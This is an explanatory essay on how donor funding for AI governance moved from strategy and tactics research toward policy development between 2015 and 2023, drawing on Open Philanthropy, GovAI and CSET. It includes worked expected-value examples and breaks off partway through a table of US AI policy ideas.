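# The shift of AI governance funding from foundational research to policy development

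## Foundational research, policy development and who pays for them

AI governance means the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how artificial intelligence affects society, and the work of designing them. Legislators, regulators and companies do much of that work. Since about 2015, a small group of philanthropic donors has paid for some of it, out of concern about AI systems far more powerful than any that existed when they started. Their early grants went largely to research on how such systems might develop and what governments and companies should aim for. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and governments took an interest, more of the people these donors support turned to drafting bills, contributing to technical standards and helping public agencies. Some people in the field worry that the research good policy depends on has grown weaker, while others think research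 still gets too much of the money.

The donors define AI governance broadly. Luke Muehlhauser led this grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, the largest of the donors. His *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) includes politics and informal norms as well as law, and companies as well as governments. His own concern was the much narrower subject of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

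In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history to correct readers, who tended to take the phrase to mean just another wave of useful gadgets. The change that followed the Industrial Revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars. The definition depends on the size of the effect and doesn't require a particular technology. In one of his examples, even a narrow system could qualify if the United States and Russia used it to automate key parts of nuclear command and it caused an unintended large-scale nuclear war.

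AI governance is separate from technical alignment work, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their designers want. Open Philanthropy funded both through one programme, and totals for "AI safety" often combine them. The dispute over funding concerns governance research, most of which is done by social scientists, lawyers, forecasters and philosophers.

### From strategy to implementation

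Sam Clarke's *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (2022) arranges AI governance work on a spectrum from foundational to applied.

Strategy research is at the foundational end and seeks high-level goals worth pursuing. One example is forecasting when transformative AI will arrive, because slowly building up a large body of experts looks like a poor plan if the date is near, and the whole subject may deserve less attention if it is very far off. Some strategy research has a known use from the start, such as estimating how much computation the human brain performs, which feeds into those forecasts. Other strategy research is exploratory. A scholar might study China's industrial policy expecting it to bear on several important questions, without knowing which. Clarke warned against equating "strategic" with "broad", since the answer to a quite narrow question can determine which goals make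 sense, and he thought narrow questions often suited junior researchers better.

Tactics researchers start with a given goal and look for a plan to reach it. One of Clarke's examples is *Mechanisms for Supporting Verifiable Claims*, a study of practices that would let outsiders check AI developers' claims about their own work. Its goals were better oversight and less pressure on companies to cut corners. People in this debate use "foundational research" to mean strategy and tactics research together.

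Policy development turns a plan into a proposal precise enough for officials to debate and adopt. Clarke's example was a white paper on how governments could monitor AI development. Advocacy means persuading decision-makers or the public to adopt a particular policy, and much of it is working out who should ask whom, and when. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, did this when it pressed for a commitment to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Civil servants then implement the policy, or companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind do if it is a corporate policy. Donors cannot implement a law themselves, but they can pay for agency support, which means staff, advice or technical help for the government bodies that do.

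Field-building, such as fellowships and introductory courses, has no fixed place on the spectrum because it supplies people to every part of it.

Clarke described policy work, at the applied end of the spectrum, as involving less individual thinking and more conversation than foundational research: meeting people to learn who has authority over a question, what they care about and what the other parties want, then working to get a group to endorse one text. A donor who moves money along the spectrum will therefore probably hire different people or ask the same people to do a different job.

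There were few people to ask. Clarke guessed in January 2022 that around 60 people worked in AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term effects. Many more people worked on the same topics for other reasons. One reader of Clarke's post commented that very few staff at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre on Clarke's lists, approached the issues from that long-term perspective.

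### Incident reporting, followed from end to end

A hypothetical proposal illustrates what each kind of worker produces. Suppose AI developers have no duty to tell anyone when their systems fail dangerously.

A strategy researcher asks whether an incident reporting scheme for AI matters compared with everything else a government might fix. She studies how disasters unfolded in other industries and how AI failures might unfold. She finds that the scheme would be very useful if serious failures tend to follow smaller ones, because governments could learn of the smaller ones early. If the first bad failure is likely to come without warning, the scheme would add little and the effort should go elsewhere. She writes a long paper that concludes with an intermediate goal, which is a nearer aim pursued because it should improve the eventual outcome of advanced AI. Her goal is for governments to learn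 of serious AI incidents soon enough to act on them.

A tactics researcher takes that sentence as the goal and compares ways to achieve it. Companies could contribute voluntarily to a public database, report in confidence to a neutral body, as pilots do after near misses, or be required by law to notify a regulator. He weighs what each option would reveal against what companies would be tempted to hide, and recommends mandatory reporting with reduced penalties for companies that come forward quickly. His paper contains a plan but no draft legislation.

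The policy developer, probably a lawyer, writes the text. She must decide which developers the reporting duty covers, whether the deadline is three days or fifteen, and whether it runs from the incident or from when an employee notices it. She must also decide which agency receives the report and whether it may publish it. She drafts a definition of "serious incident" that covers harm caused by any model "made available to the public", and a colleague notices that it would miss a dangerous failure during a company's internal testing. Clarke argued for taking policy work seriously partly because one subtle loophole like this can make a regulation useless. The same problem also arises in the European Union's AI Act, where the scope of similar reporting duties depends in part on the phrase "serious cybersecurity breach". According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident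 Reporting*, the phrase covers breaches of both the model and its physical infrastructure under official guidelines.

Next an advocate takes the draft to the legislature. He spends most of his time in meetings, and also produces a one-page summary and a letter that a dozen organisations have agreed to sign. He learns that the committee chair likes the idea but will not accept public reports, because companies in the chair's district fear the reports would reveal their trade secrets. If the bill passes, agency officials have to design the form, hire people who can understand the answers and decide which reports require a phone call the same evening. A technical specialist on a donor-funded fellowship may work with them.

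After the committee chair objects, the tactics researcher has to work out whether confidential reports would still serve the original goal, and the lawyer has to redraft the proposal. A few years later, the agency's files hold better evidence on how AI systems fail than the strategy researcher ever had, and some of it may contradict her. Clarke wrote that insight sometimes flows backwards along the spectrum, and that researchers would do well to consider whether their work could ever inform a politically feasible proposal. In early 2022, a commenter on the post doubted that any idea in AI governance had yet gone all the way from strategy to implementation.

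### The main funders

The largest funder of this work is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff and relies on Coefficient Giving to find and assess grants. AI is one of more than a dozen causes that Coefficient Giving supports, alongside malaria, lead poisoning and farm animal welfare. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it began working on AI safety in 2015.

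Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In its grant rounds, outside evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar to an applicant would do, and Tallinn decides how much to defer to each evaluator. Software uses both to suggest grant amounts, which Tallinn can adjust. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises donors. Its *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future* describes tailored recommendations for people who give more than $1 million a year, as well as pooled funds that Longview runs.

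The Long-Term Future Fund was the small-grants desk of this world, often the first to write a cheque to an individual or a new project. From 2017 it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in all. Its managers decided in August 2026 to close it, and its parent, EA Funds, has opened a separate Transformative AI Fund that covers much of the same ground. (The "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good.)

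Several of these donors came to AI through longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks of the present. Longtermists argue that humanity may last a very long time, so most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet. An event that killed everyone, or permanently fixed a bad form of society in place, would take away their chance to live, or to live well. Even a small reduction in the probability of such an event could be worth more than a large and certain benefit today, and advanced AI is one of the few things that might plausibly cause one. Muehlhauser placed Open Philanthropy's AI grants in a portfolio motivated by longtermism, though he expected much of the funded work to deal with immediate and tractable issues. The Long-Term Future Fund had a broadly longtermist remit that in its last years came to mean mostly AI, as one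 of its managers wrote in *Closing the LTFF*.

A donor can reach the same conclusion without the philosophy, since anyone who expects transformative AI within a decade or two has ordinary reasons to care how it goes. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview by Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, Tuna recalled that for most of her time in philanthropy she cared most about global health. She was glad that colleagues worked on AI but did not fully share their urgency until the evidence of rapid progress mounted.

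### Share, amount and quality

People who complain that funding has "moved away from research" tend to conflate three claims: that foundational research gets a smaller share of the money than it used to, that it gets less money in total, and that the work has become worse or people able to do it have become harder to find. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false.

In a made-up example, donors spend $10 million on AI governance in one year, $7 million of it on foundational research. Some years later they spend $50 million, $15 million of it on foundational research. The share has dropped from 70 to 30 per cent, but the amount has more than doubled. The four best strategy researchers may have left for government jobs in the meantime, in which case the larger sum pays for weaker papers. Or the money may have paid to train new researchers who are better than the old ones.

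Showing that foundational research's share of funding fell would require sorting every governance grant by type of work, year by year, under the same definitions. The published records make this hard. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), which lists most of a $34.33 million round, gives the purpose of nearly every entry as "general support". That includes $756,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Clarke's lists place GovAI under strategy research, tactics research, policy development and field-building, and nobody outside GovAI can tell how it divides the money among them. Coefficient Giving's categories do not separate research from policy development either. Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* sorts the funder's grants into visibility, safeguards and capacity. "Visibility" includes both strategic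 analysis and journalism, and "safeguards" ranges from laboratory techniques to research on regulation.

A fall in the absolute amount spent on research is in one respect easier to establish, because it requires only reliable research totals for two dates, corrected for inflation, and not a total for the whole field. But those totals have to include every substantial funder, since universities, AI companies or another donor may have made up for one donor's cuts, and some of the funding is not publicly reported. Longview Philanthropy, for instance, says in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* that it sends the reports on its private funds to the donors and does not publish them.

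Grant data cannot settle whether the quality of the research or the supply of researchers declined. Useful evidence on supply would be how many people do this research full time, where those who left have gone, and whether organisations that advertise research posts can fill them with candidates they rate highly. Clarke's figure of about 60 is a poor baseline because it includes everyone from theorists to lobbyists. Quality is harder to assess. Possible tests are whether forecasts came true, whether later policy drew on the research, and whether experts who read old and new papers without knowing their dates prefer the old ones. Each test has a bias. Judging research by its policy influence, for example, favours work that officials could use at once, and strategy research may take years to prove useful.

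## 2015 to 2021: why funders paid for research first

One of the first large gifts in this field went to researchers. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, to distribute as grants for work on the dangers of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, which added its own money in 2015, was considering the subject as a possible cause around then. It suggested that a philanthropist could fund technical research; research in law, ethics, economics and policy; or related education.

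The donors funded research first because they thought that a well-meant AI policy could easily make things worse, and that nobody yet knew enough to tell good policies from bad ones.

### Uncertainty about good and harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, argued for research first in the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about machines far more capable than people. He reasoned that a discovery lets people know something sooner, which matters little for most theorems but a great deal for questions about AI safety. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, Bostrom favoured projects that looked good across many scenarios and moral views, and in which extra effort would produce extra results. He thought strategic analysis met that standard, above all the search for "crucial considerations",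 meaning ideas that could reverse a judgement about whether an intervention is desirable. He thought the same of building up a group of capable supporters, including donors, who could respond when such ideas turned up.

In 2019, Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson made a case for strategy research on behalf of Convergence, a small research group. They quoted Bostrom's reason: "For many key parameters, we are radically uncertain even about their sign." The sign is whether an effect is positive or negative, and a donor who doesn't know this about a policy can't tell whether to fund it or fund efforts to stop it.

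A member of the reading group objected that Bostrom's preference for robust projects over those with the highest expected value looked like ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds that usually leads to worse choices. The same reader suggested a better defence of the preference, which was that insisting on robustness corrects for bias if people tend to overrate the benefits of their own projects and underrate the harms.

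Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, brought the worry into grantmaking. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, though he allowed that it might be over a century away. He considered 20 years urgent for a philanthropist because new fields grow slowly. But he believed that publicising the risks had already contributed to crude media stories, which could lead to premature or counterproductive regulation. He wanted institutions with policy expertise to study different scenarios for transformative AI, decide how governments and companies should respond to each, and work with AI scientists to identify early signs that one was coming true. He thought they could start with questions about surveillance and drones.

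### Flynn's case for postponing policy

In 2017 Carrick Flynn applied this reasoning to career advice. He had spent more than a year recruiting for the Future of Humanity Institute and managed its AI strategy programme, so he met many people eager to work on AI policy. He told them that most could not contribute directly yet.

Flynn thought the shortage was in "disentanglement research", which takes a question so muddled that nobody can say what an answer would look like and splits it into questions that ordinary specialists can study. Ben Garfinkel gave the example of asking how AI might plausibly develop and how the right policies would differ in each case. AI might improve piece by piece, as industrial machinery did, or jump suddenly from roughly its 2017 level to well beyond human ability. A good list of such scenarios would have let researchers say that a policy would help in two of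 them but not in a third, but no such list existed. Flynn had tried this kind of work himself and failed, and the only way he knew to identify people who could do it was to look for those who already had.

Flynn thought most policy work had to wait for them. He didn't know whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, or whether a country should build a national AI laboratory or make developers strictly liable for accidents. He expected mistakes to be hard to undo, because it is difficult to pass a law that is the exact opposite of one you recently lobbied for. He also didn't trust the usual rules of thumb, because he had heard thoughtful people give at least minimally plausible arguments that openness and antitrust law might do harm in this field and that greater corporate concentration might do good.

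That left very little to recommend to governments. Flynn was fairly confident that they should fund safety research, commit themselves to the common good and avoid arms races. More tentatively, he suggested that governments run joint research projects in neutral countries. Even this mild proposal was concrete enough to draw a reasonable objection. Miles Brundage, who commented on a draft, thought large new projects might leak information and politicise the subject, and that governments could instead subsidise existing developers who agreed to inspections.

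Flynn urged the policy people to pursue degrees and government jobs in the meantime, because there might be only a short time to act once the strategy became clear. Jade Leung, another reader of the draft, noticed that the plan had strategy researchers and people to carry out policies, but nobody in between to compare the possible policies. Flynn has since marked the essay "no longer endorsed", so it is evidence of how people at the institute reasoned in 2017, but not of his current views.

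Rozendal and colleagues turned the same idea into a general model. In it, research at any level starts slowly because the terms and questions are confused. It speeds up as each result suggests new questions, and slows again when the big questions have been answered or proved intractable. They advised donors to fund the highest level of research that new information could still change much. For existential risks, meaning threats of extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects, they thought this was strategy research. They also considered it safer than action, because many people work with a general paper before anybody acts on a mistake in it.

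### What a research grant was supposed to buy

Allan Dafoe led GovAI, which was then part of the Future of Humanity Institute. A draft of his that circulated in 2017 compared the field to planning a new city. Some people study the price and strength of steel, which corresponds to technical work on AI. Others study what developers, residents and businesses want and how they might cooperate. Another group draws up ideal masterplans, and the policies that would get the city built come last. His 2018 research agenda defined AI governance as the question of how humanity can best navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI.

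By 2020 Dafoe had an explanation of how this research would do good. Under what he called the product model, a donor pays for the answer to a specific question, as funders of COVID-19 vaccine research did. He thought that judging AI governance work this way badly undervalued it. Under his field-building model, research does good mostly by developing people who know the subject, have contacts and authority, train juniors, and are ready to advise when a president or chief executive has to make a decision. Dafoe guessed that about 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research came from something other than its findings.

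Dafoe's main illustration was the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his description of their dangers helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that the world would need to control them. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, quarrels over Eastern Europe, technical details of bomb-making and the characters of a few officials, none of which anyone could have planned for in 1913. Dafoe predicted that any plan for international control of AI written many years in advance would almost certainly fail, but that the people who had tried to write one would be much better prepared when the time came.

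This is a reasonable account of expertise, but it made the grants hard to judge. A donor who accepts it can justify funding papers that nobody uses by saying that the researchers are learning. The 80 per cent was a guess, and Dafoe ran an institute that depended on research grants. He added that most researchers should still focus on producing good research, since that is how a field trains and selects people.

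### The sign-uncertainty calculation

Muehlhauser's 2020 list of priorities for Open Philanthropy was headed by research on how AI might develop and which intermediate goals to pursue. He also wanted to fund field-building, advice to governments and companies, and research and advocacy for the few goals Open Philanthropy already favoured, such as better methods for gaining high assurance in advanced AI systems. He did not publish a list of these goals because his expectations about their effects were changing too much.

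He gave examples of the difficulty. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might put countries with lower safety standards in the lead. Faster AI progress might produce economic growth and calmer politics, or it might leave too little time to prepare safeguards.

Muehlhauser worked out in a footnote what this kind of doubt costs. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value is

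0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units,

or one unit for every $25,000. Now suppose the chance of achieving nothing is only 40 per cent, and there is a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm. The expected value becomes

0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units,

or one unit for every $50,000. The second grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, yet it is worth half as much. If the chance of harm rose to 40 per cent it would be worth nothing.

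Open Philanthropy practised "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. That policy did not make it bold about AI regulation, because a failed grant normally loses only the money, while a harmful one also cancels out a success elsewhere. Open Philanthropy compared grants with a minimum expected return per dollar, and uncertainty about whether pursuing a goal would help or harm could put the goal below that minimum even when its expected value was positive. Muehlhauser met this problem more often in AI governance than in some of the funder's other areas, including technical alignment research.

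### Early money for policy work

Muehlhauser opened the same statement with a story about legislation. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and no sure way to track them. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force, for which Ash Carter and his co-authors wrote a report on controlling the arsenal. Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later recalled that the senators built a consensus within about three to four weeks. Under the Nunn-Lugar Act, the United States then spent hundreds of millions of dollars helping former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

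Muehlhauser used the case only to show that governance can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk, and he warned readers not to take it as a guide to AI. It is also an imperfect model for donors. The two senators' staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter briefed them, so the foundations deserve only part of the credit. The senators also knew what policy should aim for, since hardly anyone in Washington could have wanted Soviet warheads to go missing. The AI donors were paying researchers to work that out.

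Even so, Open Philanthropy funded policy work from early on. Muehlhauser listed 37 grants that the funder made from 2015 to 2020 at least partly for their effect on AI governance, and he guessed roughly how much of each grant supported such work. The table sorts them by year. "Washington think tanks" here means the Center for a New American Security, the Wilson Center, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

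| Year | Grants listed | Over 90% for AI governance | Of these, to Washington think tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2017 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 2018 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 2019 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | 17 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 37 | 22 | 9 |

The earliest grant in the third column went to George Mason University in 2016 for the economist Robin Hanson. Dafoe received support at Yale in 2017 and at Oxford in 2018. The first Washington grant, in 2017, paid for work by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy who wrote about the risks of relying on technological superiority.

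The number of grants understates policy funding because the Georgetown grant was so large. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch CSET under Jason Matheny, who had directed the US intelligence community's research agency. CSET would follow technology developments abroad, write briefings with practical policy options and prepare people for government posts. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy argued that governments would face growing demands to act if AI kept advancing, and that the effects of their actions would depend on details nobody could foresee, so it wanted officials to have good advice at hand. It also thought national security officials focused too much on staying ahead in technology, which does nothing to prevent accidents and can encourage arms races.

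Open Philanthropy acknowledged that useful advice might not be possible yet, and that a prominent centre for security and emerging technology might attract the premature regulation that Karnofsky had feared. It relied on Matheny's caution to prevent this, and said it would have to reconsider its support if he left. It gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million that August, bringing its total to just under $102 million. By then CSET had grown to more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports.

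Other donors also paid for applied work. The Hewlett Foundation gave $2 million in November 2019 for CSET's programme on AI and cybersecurity, according to its grant record *Georgetown University*. That year the Long-Term Future Fund gave $60,000 to HIPE, a British group that helps civil servants have more effective careers, towards funding a staff member inside the Cabinet Office.

"Research first" is therefore a better description of the order in which donors thought they had to answer their questions than of their spending. They were reluctant to back particular rules but would pay for advisers. CSET fitted Bostrom's argument for building capacity, even though much of its work was applied, because well-informed officials look useful in most scenarios.

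### The 2019 dispute over near-term policy

Some researchers thought the donors drew too sharp a line between present-day policy and the distant future. Jess Whittlestone, at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) for a year's salary to study the links between the two. She argued that automated surveillance could lead to lasting authoritarian rule, and that disinformation could weaken a society's ability to handle other threats. She also said it was a good time to influence national AI strategies, because many countries were then writing them.

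The fund gave her $75,080. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who explained the decision, added a long criticism of an article by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who led her centre and its sister centre. According to Habryka's summary, they called the split between near-term and long-term camps a mistake because design choices made now might persist into much more powerful systems, governments could prepare early for foreseeable changes such as lost jobs, and today's norms and institutions would still matter later.

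Habryka thought this blurred an important difference, since unemployment among lorry drivers is bad but not on the scale of humanity losing control of its future. He also assumed that no government could yet pass a good AI regulation. For example, he argued that a rule requiring AI decisions to be explainable would be either empty or damaging, because nobody knew how to define explainability for a machine-learning system precisely enough to regulate it. Finally, he worried that if people who cared about long-term risk took sides in heated debates over automation, they might find it harder to win broad political agreement later.

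Whittlestone answered that the two sides probably had some fundamental differences of approach, but that much of the disagreement might come from poor communication. Neither had evidence on whether joining the two agendas would polarise the long-term one. Habryka's point about explainability was stronger, but it supports waiting less clearly than he supposed. If a rule fails because nobody can define its central term, one remedy is to pay lawyers and engineers to work on the definition, which is policy development.

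### Three bottlenecks in 2021

In 2021 Muehlhauser, giving his own views and not his employer's, said he had struggled to spend money on AI governance as fast as he wanted because very few people shared the longtermist outlook behind the grants. He estimated that a few thousand people in the world did, and that only a small number of them had the right skills and interests. The great majority of his governance grants had gone to people who, as far as he knew, didn't share that outlook and might never have heard of it.

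He could have funded many more such people if he had known which intermediate goals to give them. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field and found very little agreement about which would do more good than harm. They disagreed even about whether slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely. There was perhaps less consensus than a few years before, which he thought might be partly because the field now had more veterans.

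Donors could not easily hand research on the goals to outsiders, because people who approach a question with a different motive tend to study a different part of it. Donors needed clear goals before they could employ outsiders, and they needed insiders, who were scarce, to do the strategy research that would identify those goals.

Muehlhauser warned newcomers that several people, including himself, had attempted such research for years without clearly improving matters. He suggested they build skills and credibility for a "crunch time" when governments and companies would make the most important decisions. He thought crunch time would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060, if it came before 2100.

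A commenter with experience of helping governments plan for the long term was surprised by this. The commenter thought work on intermediate goals was highly neglected and fairly tractable, and asked where the published lists of candidate goals, scenario exercises and tabletop games were. People at GovAI, CSET and other institutes had repeatedly said that policy research was not happening or was another organisation's job. The commenter had found it fairly easy to identify a sensible goal, which was to equip people with influence over AI to make good decisions in a crisis. Policies followed from that goal, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI systems.

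Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of this work in private, but it had usually failed to convince anyone who did not already agree with its conclusions. People disagreed even about whether to aim for making governments better informed about AI. Some objected more because they doubted it would matter much than because they feared it would do harm.

The commenter was right to ask for work in the open, since private papers that fail to persuade their few readers are no use to anyone else. But Muehlhauser also had a point, because he needed goals that were clearly good and important enough to justify large sums, and people in the field disagreed about the value of the commenter's own example.

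### How good was the case for waiting?

Extending Muehlhauser's numbers helps to answer this. Suppose a study could establish for certain whether the grant worth 20 units would help, harm or do nothing. The donor would then make the grant only in the 40 per cent of cases where it helps, and the expected value would double to 40 units, before counting the money saved. A study with a one-in-five chance of finding the answer would raise the expected value only to 24 units (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 20). If the opportunity lost half its value while the donor waited, even a certain answer would yield only 20 units (0.4 × 50), the same as making the grant without the study.

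By 2021 there was little sign that strategy research would settle the main questions. In 2019 a commenter had told Rozendal and colleagues that such research had probably found nearly all the crucial considerations it could reliably find, and that they could refute this claim by producing valuable results within a few years. Muehlhauser likewise reported hundreds of hours of inconclusive discussion. He credited some studies with small gains in clarity, including forecasts of when transformative AI might arrive and work on the computer chip supply chain by CSET, a centre that Open Philanthropy had set up to advise policymakers. Applied work could therefore inform strategy too, and the two did not have to come in a fixed order.

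The harm from delay is harder to estimate. Rozendal and colleagues admitted that acting on a best guess could be better than waiting if powerful AI was near, or if others were about to take steps that would be hard to reverse. They believed some such steps were already under way. But Muehlhauser observed in 2020 that transformative AI was beyond the planning horizon of most people who might act on it. A bill to license the developers of such systems would probably have found few sponsors in 2018, so donors lost little by not pressing for one.

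Given what they knew, the donors were right not to lobby for particular laws. They had less reason to neglect policy design, since an unpublished draft rule binds nobody and writing it reveals which terms nobody can define. Yet the gap that Leung saw in Flynn's plan in 2017 was still there in 2021, when the institutes were telling a visitor that policy research was somebody else's job. The donors could have answered that published drafts attract attention and that legislators may adopt them too soon, or cited Dafoe's prediction that early blueprints would fail. But Dafoe valued failed plans for what they taught the planners, and that applies to a draft statute as much as to a research paper. He also expected that paying for specific answers would make more sense as particular governance problems became clearer, more urgent and in need of a written solution.

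## 2022 to 2024: funders and research groups turn to policy

Two events in November 2022 ended the conditions in which donors had been waiting. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and AI governance lost one of its biggest donors, the charitable fund of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. On 30 November, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Within a year, officials who had shown little interest in transformative AI were asking what to do about it, and Muehlhauser had published a list of twelve goals, after finding hardly any in 2021 that his colleagues agreed were worth funding.

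Some researchers had begun turning to policy before either event. In August 2022 GovAI set up a policy team, citing a shortage of rigorous work on what governments and AI companies should do in the next few years. The team would mainly develop policy from a long-run perspective, and spend some of its time on advice and advocacy. In October the US government restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so governance researchers had a major policy to assess, whether or not their strategy was ready.

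### FTX, ChatGPT and the politics of 2023

The FTX Future Fund had opened only in February 2022. Open Philanthropy later described it as a large funder of work on AI risks and pandemic prevention, and said that the fund's collapse left a sizeable gap. Open Philanthropy's own available assets fell by half, then recovered to about a quarter below their earlier level. It still invited applications from Future Fund grantees hurt by the collapse, according to its list of grants.

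Losing a donor left research groups more dependent on Open Philanthropy, so a change of mind among a few of its staff mattered more. The loss didn't in itself favour policy over research.

ChatGPT gave politicians and journalists an AI system they could try for themselves. OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, which Jaan Tallinn had co-founded, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

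Congress held hearings on AI in 2023. On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the developers of the most capable models. In July senators heard from Anthropic's chief executive and from Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. On 1 and 2 November the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm.

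Donors had helped bring some of this about. The Center for AI Safety was an Open Philanthropy grantee, and other grantees contributed to the summit and the executive order. Part of the attention that led funders to pay for policy work therefore came from work they had already funded, which makes it hard to treat the politics of 2023 as a purely external cause of the shift.

### Why waiting became expensive

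The American political scientist John Kingdon popularised the idea of a policy window in the 1980s. In his account, a government acts on a problem when people recognise it, politicians have a reason to take it up and somebody has a workable proposal ready. The seriousness of the problem is seldom enough on its own. These conditions coincide only for a limited period, so anyone who starts drafting a proposal after the window opens may finish after it has closed.

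In 2023 AI was a recognized issue and political conditions favored action, but there were few policy proposals. GovAI (2023) wrote in its annual report that governments and companies felt pressure to act but were unsure what to do. It said that the high-level options were unclear, concrete proposals were scarce, and the institutions were struggling to hire or train experts who could help.

The numbers that Muehlhauser used to explain sign uncertainty also show what a window does to the case for research. His uncertain grant was worth 20 units. A study with a one-in-five chance of establishing whether the grant would help or harm raised that to 24. Waiting for the study therefore pays only if the chance that the opportunity will still exist afterwards is above

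20 ÷ 24 ≈ 83 per cent.

In 2018 a donor could easily believe that a policy grant could wait, since no legislature was about to regulate advanced AI. In the summer of 2023, a donor who thought there was a one-in-four chance that attention would move elsewhere within a year would have done better to make the grant than to wait.

The sum omits a change in the likely result of staying out of policy, which probably mattered more. When Carrick Flynn advised people in 2017 to hold back from policy, the likely alternative to a badly chosen AI law was no law. By mid-2023, the alternative was a law, order or treaty written by other people, many of whom had less interest in catastrophic risk, so holding back no longer protected anyone from bad policy.

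Mistakes made during a policy window also last longer. Michael Aird co-led the AI governance team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors. He described the dangers in a 2023 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*. Policies tend to stay in place even when a better one would have been available a year later. Early descriptions of a problem also stick, and if officials saw AI risk mainly as Chinese misuse, they might overlook the danger from systems built by their own country's companies. Aird worried most about the subject becoming associated with one political party.

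Aird still wanted people to act. Some measures, such as treaties, take years to prepare, so if the field thinks they have even a modest chance of being useful, it has to start early and be willing to drop them later. Companies can change their practices much faster, so work on those could wait longer. Aird also thought people could learn by acting. A researcher who shows officials an early draft of a proposal finds out whether they consider it remotely reasonable, and if they never will, there is little point in spending three years estimating its benefits.

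Berger and Oehlsen similarly wrote that Open Philanthropy would test several theories of how to do good and adjust as it learned, because experts still disagreed about how AI would develop and how different policies would affect the risks. In 2017, Flynn had treated the same uncertainty as a reason to finish the research before starting on policy.

### Muehlhauser's twelve ideas

In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) began by quoting his earlier statement that it was hard to know which intermediate goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. "Much has changed since then", he wrote, and he listed a dozen policies that he guessed would reduce existential risk. The post appeared on 17 April 2023, after ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the call for a pause, which could have influenced it, but before the extinction statement, Altman's testimony and the Bletchley summit.

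Most of the ideas concern "frontier models". Muehlhauser used the term for models with very general abilities or, more simply, for any model whose training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it) passes some threshold. His example of a threshold was the amount of compute that $1 billion could buy at the time.

| Idea | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Export controls on software | Limit the spread of frontier models, including some remote access to them |
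| Security features on advanced chips | Let authorities check compliance, monitor use or shut chips down remotely |
| Chip tracking, with licences for large clusters | Show the government where developers could train dangerous models |
| Licences to develop frontier models | Give the government sight of development and some control over it |
| Information security rules | Protect models from theft, including while they are in training |
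| Testing requirements | Subject models to safety tests, some of them by an independent auditor |
| Funding for selected alignment, interpretability and evaluation research | Improve methods for understanding and controlling models |
| Funding for defensive security research | Make theft of models harder |
| A narrow antitrust exemption | Let competing developers cooperate on safety and security |
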